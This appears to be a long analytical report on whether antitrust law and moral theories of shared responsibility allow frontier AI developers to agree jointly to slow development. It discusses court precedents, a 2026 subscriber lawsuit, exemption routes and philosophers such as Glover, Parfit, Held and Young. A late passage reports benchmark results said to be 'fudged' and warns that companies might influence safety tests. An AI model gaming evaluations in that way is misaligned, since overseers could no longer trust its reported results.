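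In 1969 the Justice Department brought a case over this kind of agreement, accusing the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install it only on common dates, so that none could get ahead of the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. They allegedly delayed something that made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they think is dangerous. But the case helps explain why the law distrusts such agreements, since companies that want to avoid the expense of competing can usually find a respectable reason for doing so.

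The wording and structure of a deal also matter. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second very differently, even if the research ended up delaying every company's models.

### Two precedents that block a safety defence

Developers would want to argue that their agreement made the world safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society said that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, hasty work that would make bridges and buildings dangerous.

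The Court held that the rule was illegal, whether or not the society was right about the danger. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks only how an agreement affects competition. A company cannot base its defense on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The Court said that the argument for treating an industry as an exception is "properly addressed to Congress", which can exempt it.

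The developers would be making an uncomfortably similar argument, that competition makes AI companies hasty and haste is dangerous, so they agreed to compete less. Holland & Knight says the choice between the two tests decides the outcome for a pacing agreement. That may overstate the developers' chances under the more lenient test, since *Professional Engineers* limits what a defendant can argue even under that test.

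The other hard case is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers in Washington, DC, handled most of the criminal cases of defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983 about 90% of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more, and within about two weeks it raised the rate to $35.

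The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates had been too low and that higher pay had given poor defendants better lawyers. It still ruled the boycott illegal in itself, as a form of price fixing. The lawyers were free to lobby the city together for a raise, but not to jointly withhold their work to get one. By the same reasoning, good results would not make an agreement between AI developers lawful if a court classed it as a naked restraint, meaning one that only limits competition.

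Developers could point out that the lawyers wanted more money, while a slowdown might reduce its members' revenue. But a slowdown can also save each member a lot of money on computing power, so a court might not accept that they gained nothing. The Supreme Court cited both precedents as recently as 2021, in *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about payments to college athletes, when it unanimously refused to make an exception for the social value of college sport.

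Rivals can still defend an agreement that helps competition. A common test, for example, could let customers compare rival models and reward the safer one. The Court has also been reluctant to condemn unfamiliar kinds of agreement without examining them fully. These arguments are much stronger for a shared test than for a shared limit on the pace of development.

### Which agreements are riskiest?

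No court has ruled on an agreement about AI safety, so any ranking of such agreements is a matter of judgement. The most important factor is whether each developer remains free to decide what to build and when to sell it.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | What to build, when to release it and how to respond to a threat | Low |
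| Joint safety research | Its own models and timetable | Low |
| Common test standards | Whether to release a model, whatever the result | Low to moderate |
| Capability checkpoints | Its speed up to the checkpoint | High |
| Limits on training computation | How to use the computing power it is allowed | Very high |
| Agreed release dates | What to release, but not when | Very high |

Sharing a jailbreak or the signs of an attempted theft carries little legal risk, as long as the companies do not also discuss prices or release plans. The Frontier Model Forum's members also share "capabilities of concern", which is riskier because a company that warns its rivals about what its unreleased model can do may also reveal what it will sell next.

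Common standards carry more legal risk when they exclude someone. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), manufacturers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused to shield one of these manufacturers from a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust suit. The planned standards body SAFA could face a similar complaint from the open-model developers it leaves out.

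Under a capability checkpoint, if a model can, for example, break into well-defended computers unaided, its developer will not train it further or release it until it has passed certain safety tests. Developers could argue that a checkpoint is a quality standard and that anyone who passes it may continue without slowing down. But they would also be agreeing to withhold products that customers might want, which looks like a restriction of output. Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme is legally riskier still, because one company's failure would stop its rivals' work too.

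A cap on training computation limits the main input to a new model. Agreed release dates are legally riskier, because they remove competition to be first without requiring any safety work. The agreements with the greatest legal risk are therefore mostly those that would most change the structure of the race.

Embedded evaluators avoid the problem, because a developer can let outsiders in without asking its rivals to do anything.

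### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first test came on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, when four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

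The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

The complaint's main evidence is the endorsements that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave Amodei's essay on 12 September. It also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees at several laboratories, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

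This is weak evidence of an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to allege facts suggesting that companies actually agreed, not just that they independently acted alike. The endorsements didn't commit anyone to anything specific. The July statement explains why companies might want an agreement, but it was an appeal to governments, and antitrust law generally protects such joint appeals. Evidence of private talks between the companies would make the case much stronger.

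The subscribers would also have to prove they lost something. A federal judge, Rita Lin, recently dismissed a claim by consumers who said Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The consumers had offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without the deals (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). The AI subscribers could struggle to meet the same requirement, because the companies' models kept improving quickly that autumn.

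The reported disputes so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the others and invoked arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself. The case remains a proposed class action. The judge's decision did not settle whether the four companies ever made an agreement, and no ruling on the case's central claim is known.

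Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. The companies' lawyers now have a concrete reason to advise them to say less to one another, including about safety.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it would not need to take part in them. Altman, however, says in the Los Angeles Times version of Huamani's story that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting to provide confidence in its safety.

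By October, others were describing a larger request. According to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers compare test results or discuss a possible rule, but they would need something like the broader exemption to put a joint limit on the pace of development into effect.

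Officials past and present responded with suspicion. Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, collects four of their replies:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety. He promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.
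- Lina Khan, who chaired the Commission under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous, unvetted or defective products.
- Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

Two Trump appointees and two Biden appointees largely agree, though for different reasons. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request "a ruse".

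Kanter's argument that developers do not need an agreement to be careful is only partly right. Nothing in antitrust law stops a company from testing its model for another three months. But in the two-developer game, a company that is careful alone usually loses, so Kanter's answer works only if something else, such as liability or regulation, penalizes haste.

Khan's laws have a similar limit. They can punish a company for selling a defective product, but they don't apply to training a model that the company has not yet sold, and they usually apply after the harm has occurred.

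### How developers could get permission

Developers have several ways to reduce the legal risk of working together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. That is true of safety work in general, but the case for a waiver is mainly about agreements on the pace of development.

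| Route | Who must act | What it gives | Does it help with pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A statement of whether it intends to sue | Possibly, but customers and states can still sue |
| Agency guidance | Justice Department, usually with the Federal Trade Commission | General advice on what they will tolerate | The 2014 model does not |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by notifying both agencies | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No |
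| Defense Production Act agreement | The president or a delegate, with the attorney general | A defence against antitrust suits | Possibly, if it serves national defence |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Whatever protection Congress writes | Yes |

A business review letter is the most practical first step. To get one, companies describe an agreement they have not yet carried out, and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge it. The Federal Trade Commission issues similar advisory opinions. Developers could describe one capability checkpoint in detail, which would give either agency a specific question to answer instead of a general argument about waivers. The letter would not stop a subscriber from suing, although a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

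General guidance would help companies that don't want to ask about every meeting. Woodward has alluded to a model for it, a 2014 joint statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as the signature of an attack, but not plans for output. A developer could therefore rely on the same reasoning to warn a rival about a jailbreak, but not to negotiate how much computing power each may use.

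The agencies issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Woodward's department had also been considering guidance specifically on AI safety, but it does not seem to have issued any by early December. On 17 November the Chamber, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them still wanted guidance. The Justice Department published a nine-page memo about AI on 3 December, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as advice on how companies should use AI and comply with existing laws. The memo tells companies to have rigorous internal controls and says the department will not become a "general regulator" of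 AI. Developers still lacked guidance on what they may agree with one another.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and has since widened, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies of their venture face only single damages. These protections suit a shared laboratory for alignment research but not a slowdown, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research. The act also covers bodies that set standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies that take part in them. SAFA might therefore get some protection that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

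The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement if the president or a delegate finds a possible direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used this procedure to let suppliers of masks and other medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic.

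Unlike the pandemic suppliers' efforts to deliver more, an AI slowdown would reduce output, so the government would have to explain how slower development helps the country's defence. It could do so if the danger is a swarm of agents that could disable the internet, but Trump opposes tougher controls on AI and is unlikely to make that case, and the companies could not start the process without him.

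Developers also cannot rely on informal encouragement from officials. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, even if officials had "winked at" the programme. Trump's signature on the White House Accord therefore would not protect developers that used its meetings to agree to limit the pace of development.

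Only Congress can give complete protection, and it can keep that protection narrow. In 2015 it exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats but kept the ban on fixing prices and dividing markets. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption for AI. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harm competition, and another thought technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, but the next administration could also withdraw it more easily.

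### What European law adds

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly bans agreements between companies that limit "technical development", so a pact on pace fits its wording more closely than the Sherman Act's. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had not fixed prices. The Commission can also act without proof of a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that an official, commenting on pricing algorithms, said concerted practices or an exchange of information are enough. Article 101 does allow an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, but only if consumers get a fair share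 of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A common safety test could meet those conditions. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because its benefit would be avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

### Is an exemption necessary?

The officials who say that no exemption is needed are right about most of what developers do together now. The companies can share information about threats, pay for joint research and design common tests, provided that they do not share their commercial plans or use the tests to exclude rivals. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for a developer that fails to do these things.

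The arguments that existing law permits cooperation are much less convincing when the cooperation concerns pace. Mondaq's commentary accepts that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about the speed of development, output or release dates, which a pacing agreement would have to govern. The agencies could issue new guidance promising not to sue, but they could not overturn *Professional Engineers* or stop subscribers from going to court. One of the Chamber's experts thinks *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against competition. A joint speed limit would therefore need a Defense Production Act agreement or an act of Congress to be reasonably secure against legal challenge.

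Congress could also make the exemption unnecessary by setting the pace of development by law. If a law makes every frontier developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, Section 1 does not apply to the wait, because the developers have not agreed to it among themselves. They can legally lobby for such a law together, as the lawyers in Washington could have lobbied for higher pay. This would also answer part of Ferguson's suspicion, since the companies would be asking for a rule that binds them, not for permission to make private deals. The largest firms could still shape the rule to suit themselves.

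## Can shared responsibility justify rivals acting together?

Even if Congress let developers agree to slow down, they would still need to show that they are the right people to make that agreement. The moral case for joint action starts from the claim that developers share responsibility for reducing the danger because they are creating it together. Each developer can reply that it bears little responsibility, because if it stopped, someone else would build the same system.

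### "If we stop, someone else will build it"

This excuse is much older than the AI race. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the world would be better without such research but correctly points out that another qualified person would take the job. A hired killer could make the same argument. Because someone can be found to do almost anything, accepting the argument in every case would justify almost any act.

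People who offer this excuse may mean that their act makes very little difference, or that it makes none. Glover answers the first claim with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. By the next week they have developed scruples. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit now takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. The villagers go just as hungry as before, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

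Under what Glover calls the principle of divisibility, if 100 similar acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm, even if its own effect is too small to notice. In his example, each bandit takes only one bean from each of 100 bowls, but still ends up with 100 beans, which is one person's lunch. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that it is only a small part of a large industry.

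The claim that one company's withdrawal would make no difference at all is harder to answer. Glover accepts that divisibility does not apply where the result depends on a sharp threshold. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who is already winning easily changes nothing. Similarly, if one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe and several companies can build it, it may change nothing if one of them withdraws.

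Epoch AI's scores for June 2026 give a rough idea of how replaceable the leaders were. If OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped alone, the other would have reached the next stage at about the same time. If both had stopped, Google would have needed about five months to catch up with them, and if all five American developers had stopped, Alibaba would have needed about seven. The excuse that stopping would make no difference was therefore roughly true for either leader alone, but not for both together.

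Glover argues that even a replaceable scientist should consider the side effects of taking the job. If he refuses, he can do more useful research and campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves. For example, falling confidence in a currency leads people to sell it, which lowers confidence further. The excuse can start a spiral, because a developer that keeps announcing that its rivals will never stop gives them a reason to keep going. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

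Side effects can also favour taking the job. Glover's scientist might accept it and work as slowly as he could without being sacked, so that the weapons arrived later than a keener replacement would have delivered them. A developer that says the frontier is safer with a careful company at it is making a similar argument. The argument can be sound only if the company does the work differently. Glover worries that the scientist's constant pretence would spread to the rest of his life. A developer doesn't have to pretend, but it must satisfy customers and investors to keep its place, and every concession makes it more like the careless rival it wanted to keep out.

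### Harm that rivals do together

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different answer to the excuse. He rejected giving each participant a fixed share of the total harm, as Glover's principle does. He thought people should look at the difference each act makes. But he added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself.

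Parfit's best-known example is the Harmless Torturers, which the New Statesman retells. A thousand torturers face a thousand victims, each wired to an instrument. When a torturer presses his button, the current rises slightly in every instrument. Once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, the victims are in severe pain, though no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argued that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

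On this view, developers could be acting wrongly by racing even if none of them could reduce the danger by stopping. A case for shared responsibility depends on this claim. But Parfit later changed his mind, arguing in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why such acts are wrong, as long as we count every effect, however small or unlikely.

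Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and a developer's withdrawal would lower the chance of it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Withdrawing would save 1,000 lives on average, so "someone else will build it" would be a terrible excuse for continuing, even though it would be nearly true.

Parfit's draft also discusses two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Given the other's shot, neither man shortened the victim's life. But if they had agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot. Rival developers resemble the gunmen when they make that agreement. They decide repeatedly, and each can see what the others have announced, so a company that plans a larger training run makes its rivals' next runs more likely.

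Sometimes nobody can improve the outcome alone. Parfit pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. In a "flat valley", a person who changes course alone makes the outcome neither better nor worse, so he should do it if there is any chance that enough others will too. On a "lower peak", a person who changes course alone makes the outcome worse, so he first needs to know what the others will do.

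Both situations can arise in the AI race. A developer that runs an extra week of tests loses little and may encourage others, which is close to a flat valley. If the most careful developer withdrew for a year and left the lead to the most careless, it could be stepping off a lower peak. A developer can't tell whether a long pause would help or do harm until it knows what its rivals will do, so developers have a reason to talk to one another even if Parfit was right to abandon the idea of collective wrongdoing.

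### Can an unorganised group be responsible?

People can blame a company for the decisions its board makes, but the industry as a whole has no such board. In *The limits of joint duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2014) calls groups with no established way to make decisions random or unstructured. Philosophers disagree about whether any group can be responsible separately from its members (*Collective Moral Responsibility*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Those who think that only individuals can be responsible would hold the company's executives responsible, rather than the company or the industry.

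Virginia Held argued in her 1970 article *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* that unorganised groups can be morally responsible. In her main example, strangers on an underground train watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop him together but do nothing. Held thought they were responsible for failing to act because any reasonable person could see what they needed to do.

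Sometimes the right action is less obvious, as when bystanders disagree about how to free a man from a collapsed building. Held argued that they might then not be responsible for failing to take the best course of action, but could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose a course.

The developers are more like the people at the collapsed building. Nobody knows how fast AI should be developed, and companies disagree about how dangerous it is, so it would be hard to blame them for failing to adopt a particular limit but much easier to blame them for having no way to decide on one. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum have also had more than three years to organise, while strangers on a train may have only a minute.

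The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* sets out another problem, which is how to divide a group's responsibility among its members. Held thought that if an unorganised group is responsible for failing to act, every member is too, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects that this is unfair to a member who does everything right. In his version, the attacker is too strong for any one passenger. One woman calls the police and asks the others to help her stop him, but they avoid her eyes, and the victim suffers further harm before the police arrive. She belongs to the group that failed, but she is not to blame.

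Schmid's solution is to attribute the failure to the whole group but blame those who refused, because they kept the group from acting. This requires the members to be jointly aware of the problem as something "we" are failing to deal with. The leading developers probably meet this condition, since their chief executives have discussed the race in public and answered one another's statements about it.

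A developer could therefore escape blame by making its rivals a serious offer that they turned down. Schmid's passenger asks for help, waits for a nod and is ready to act as soon as she gets one. An executive who says he would support a pause if everyone else paused, but never proposes a date, a length or a way to check compliance, has done less than she has.

Stephanie Collins gives similar practical advice without holding the group responsible. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), she argues that only something able to make decisions can have a duty to act, so an unorganised crowd has none. Its members instead have individual duties to take steps towards forming a body that can act. Once that body exists, it has the duty to solve the problem.

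On Collins's view, a developer owes the public a real effort to create a body that could slow the whole industry, but not the slowdown itself, which it can't produce alone. The developer could propose a way of making decisions, help choose an inspector, pay its share of the costs, and accept results it dislikes. The planned standards body SAFA would be a step in that direction if its decisions bound its members. Competition law limits what a private body may decide, since judges won't accept safety as a reason for rivals to compete less. But the body need not be private, so a developer can also fulfill Collins's duty by working to create a public regulator.

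Developers could defend themselves with an example by Sara Rachel Chant, which Schmid discusses. Three gunmen stand in a circle, each aiming at the next. Nearby is a child dying of thirst, whom they could save if each gave the last of his water. Whoever lowers his gun may get shot, so none of them is personally to blame for standing still, and Chant concludes that only the three together are responsible for the child's death. Developers are less trapped than the gunmen, since OpenAI and Anthropic each made limited pauses in 2026 and neither lost its place in the race.

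### A responsibility to change the structure

Held's and Collins's arguments suit emergencies that a few people could deal with. Iris Marion Young wanted to explain harms that many people produce by following ordinary rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the owner is converting the building. Sandy needs a car to reach her job, and after paying for it she can't afford the deposit on another flat. She may become homeless although everyone she has dealt with has behaved acceptably.

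Young called this structural injustice. She thought that everyone who helps produce an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. A court would instead look for someone who had broken a rule and hold that person liable. In her view, people can meet this shared responsibility only by acting with others. How much each should do, and what kind of action they should take, depends on four parameters.

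| Parameter | What it asks | How it applies to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | How much can this agent influence the process? | A great deal, because their training and release schedules set the pace |
| Privilege | How much does it gain from the process? | They gain revenue, investment and influence, so they can better afford to change |
| Interest | Does it have its own reasons to want change? | Mixed: every developer wants to avoid a disaster, but the leaders also want to keep their lead |
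| Collective ability | Can it use existing organisations to act with others? | High, through the Frontier Model Forum and perhaps SAFA, though within the limits of competition law |

Developers bear a large share of the responsibility under the four parameters, but not all of it. An engineer at Anthropic has little power over the company's schedule, but earns a good salary from the race and could suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else. The employees' letter of July 2026 shows that engineers also have some collective ability. Young would ask more of an engineer than of someone who uses a chatbot to write letters, and more of a chief executive than of either.

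### Is the race pure, avoidable or deliberate?

Maeve McKeown, a political philosopher, refined Young's theory because it did not distinguish clearly enough between people caught up in a structure and people powerful enough to change it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises her three kinds of structural injustice. A pure injustice results from people acting in morally acceptable ways, without wanting to exploit anyone. In an avoidable injustice, powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, as when rich states leave people homeless. In a deliberate injustice, powerful agents maintain the structure for their own gain. McKeown's example is multinational companies that threaten to leave a country unless its government keeps garment workers' wages low.

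Young's idea fits the AI race less well than homelessness, because a catastrophe would harm the developers too. McKeown's question is still worth asking, because it is unfair that the developers collect most of the profits and make the decisions while billions of people bear part of the risk without any say in it.

The race looks like a pure injustice if no developer can leave it without being replaced. Nobody designed it, and in the Chicago economists' model, companies may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. The defence that a developer would simply be replaced works better for a small company than for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose decisions the rest of the industry watches.

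The race is arguably avoidable, because a few companies hold most of the power, know about the danger and already have a forum in which to discuss it. Branford and Kraft call one part of the race avoidable, the competition for high scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. They argue that this competition marginalises researchers who can't afford to take part and steers work away from areas such as less widely spoken languages. Most people involved mean well, but well-funded laboratories benefit from the system and can change it, so they bear more of the responsibility, though not all of it.

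To show that the race is deliberate, critics would need evidence that a powerful company keeps it going for gain. They could cite Mark Zuckerberg's rejection of industry-wide coordination on safety standards, though a company may oppose coordination because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. They could also cite Anthropic's policy of dropping its restraint when it loses a significant lead, though a company may do this because it thinks holding back has become useless. It would be much more damning if a company lobbied against a rule after its own staff had privately told it the rule was necessary.

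"Avoidable" best describes how developers test their models and report problems, because each company could improve these practices tomorrow. The pace of the race is also avoidable, but the companies can't slow it alone because none of them can bind a rival that refuses to slow down, whereas governments can. McKeown's example of an avoidable injustice is one that states could end, so her theory places part of the responsibility for the race on Congress and the president.

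### What does a developer owe when others refuse?

Suppose five developers should each pay $1 billion towards a $5 billion safety programme, and two refuse. The other three could pay $1 billion each and leave the programme $2 billion short, or pay about $1.67 billion each and complete it.

Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people need not do more for others than they would have to if everybody did their part. Otherwise, selfish people could increase everyone else's duties by refusing to do their own. On this view, the three developers owe $1 billion each.

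In a common objection, two adults stand beside a pond where two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save one child, but one walks away. The other saves a child and could easily save the second too. Few people think she may go home because she has done her half. The second child should not die because the other adult was selfish. Likewise, if the safety programme protects the public, the three willing developers should probably cover the shortfall, at least while they can afford it.

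However, a developer can't always make up for what others fail to do. It can pay for a rival's share of research, but it can't pause a rival's training run. If a rival should have paused for three months and didn't, another company can't make up for that by pausing for six. A developer willing to slow down therefore has to ask whether doing so alone does any good.

In the two-developer game, one developer's care lowers the risk even if its rival rushes. A developer that holds back also gives its rivals a chance to do the same and shows the public that holding back is possible. In Tan's model, however, holding back at the last moment only lets the other player deploy.

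Glover's essay contains a warning for companies that would rather withdraw than take part in something dangerous. He discusses the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover admires people who live by it but doubts that it is always a good guide, because avoiding personal wrongdoing may leave other people worse off. A careful developer that left the frontier to a careless one might ease its staff's consciences but leave everyone else in more danger.

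Fairness supports something between withdrawing and carrying on as usual, because it gives a developer a reason to match the restraint its rivals show, but not to go far beyond it. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, notes that philosophers tend to think free riding is wrong because the free rider does not return what others contribute. A developer that speeds up while its rival pauses for safety is taking advantage of the pause. If everyone is rushing, a developer that rushes too isn't free riding, although it still adds to the danger.

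This duty can apply even if the unfairness does not burden the others. Glover thinks it is unfair not to help push a car uphill, because that makes the work harder for the rest, but not unfair to skip voting, because that makes voting no harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, replies that someone who cares about fairness thinks it is bad to leave the work to others even when this does not add to their burden. Developers do not need to settle this dispute, because a company that exploits a rival's pause makes it harder for the rival to keep pausing.

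A developer must at least be ready to join others, just as Schmid's passenger must look for partners even though she need not face the attacker alone. It should also take precautions on its own, as long as they don't give the lead to a less careful developer. But nearly every developer can believe that its rivals are less careful, so a company should not be the only judge of when its own duty to hold back ends.

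### Why responsibility does not confer authority

Developers may owe the public a great deal for the danger they create, but this gives them no right to decide for the people affected. Similarly, a driver who causes a pile-up on a motorway owes help to the people she has injured, but she does not gain the right to close the road or fine other drivers.

A joint slowdown would affect many people outside the industry. Delaying AI by a year could delay new cures by a year, and some patients might die waiting. The delay could also prevent a disaster that would have killed far more people. Someone has to weigh those lives against each other, but the companies have no special claim to do it. Their customers have not agreed, by subscribing to a chatbot, to let them decide how quickly medicine should advance.

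The developers would also be judging their own case, and John Locke thought preventing this was one of the main reasons for having governments. A developer might sincerely set the limit for dangerous models just above its own best model and just below its rival's next one. A slowdown would also suit the leading developers best, however good their motives.

Past benchmarks give reason for caution. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by Epoch AI. Both organizations kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the test. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". This doesn't prove that a company would cheat on a safety test,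 but a test that could stop a training run would matter much more to a company than a score in an advertisement, and so would be more tempting to influence.

Supporters of joint action can rightly reply that the public never consented to the race either, so a slowdown is no worse than the race on this point. A developer also needs nobody's permission to withhold its own unfinished model. Consent becomes a more serious problem when companies agree on limits that shut out newcomers or keep a useful product from everyone, because they are then using their combined power over people who cannot vote them out or go elsewhere.

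### The reply from urgency

The strongest defence of private joint action is that there may be no time for anything else, just as a passer-by who sees smoke may break a neighbour's window without waiting for the fire brigade. If Amodei is right that a much more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within six to twelve months, waiting for a perfectly democratic procedure could be disastrous. By early December 2026, Congress had still not limited the pace of AI development.

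Schmid's account of strangers who must act together supports this reply but also limits it. He says we expect them to do so "at least until the relevant organization appears on the scene". The passer-by's permission to break the window does not extend to staying and running the house.

The AI race may last much longer than an emergency like a house fire. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. If companies held emergency powers for that long, those powers would amount to private government. The companies that declare the emergency also hold much of the evidence for it, and outsiders can't easily check whether the danger is as close as they say.

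An elected government that declines to legislate has still made a choice, and developers can't claim public authority to overrule it. That holds even if President Trump is badly wrong to resist tougher controls, as his critics may think.

Urgency can therefore justify only narrow and temporary measures. After an accident like the Hugging Face incident, for example, developers might impose a 60-day halt on the type of test that caused it and publish their reasons. An outside body would check that developers were complying, any developer could join on the same terms, and only a public authority could extend the halt. The companies would still need to deal with competition law, but they would not be claiming a lasting right to control the pace of AI.

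### What developers may do together

Shared responsibility gives developers good reason to disclose more. They can't organise a response to a danger that only one of them knows about, and the public can't judge whether a slowdown is worthwhile if it sees only the results that companies choose to publish. A developer that tells regulators and rivals about a serious failure helps others decide what to do, while leaving the decision to them.

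Shared responsibility also supports matching a rival's restraint. When a rival pauses for a credible safety reason, a developer should not use the pause to get ahead, and should consider pausing similar work itself. It can decide this on its own, without a private agreement on pace. The duty is weaker if the rival's reason turns out to be false, or if matching the pause would let a more careless company take the lead.

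Finally, developers should push for rules that someone else can enforce. Juvshik argues that where trust and goodwill are not enough to prevent free riding, regulation is often the only alternative, and that it must carry real penalties. Developers can supply evidence and suggest the wording of a law. Their support is most convincing when the rule would disadvantage them, for example if the leading company backs a limit that would apply to its own next model first.

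None of this entitles developers to set the limit on risk, decide who may compete, or punish companies that never agreed to their terms. Those decisions belong to a body that answers to the public and can change that limit even if the developers object.

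## What would a binding law have to contain?

A law can slow the race only if it makes rushing a bad bet for every developer at once. The two-developer game and the fate of earlier promises suggest that the law has to:

1. cover every company that could take the lead
2. apply while a developer is training a model or using it in-house, as well as when it releases the model
3. cost more to break than to keep
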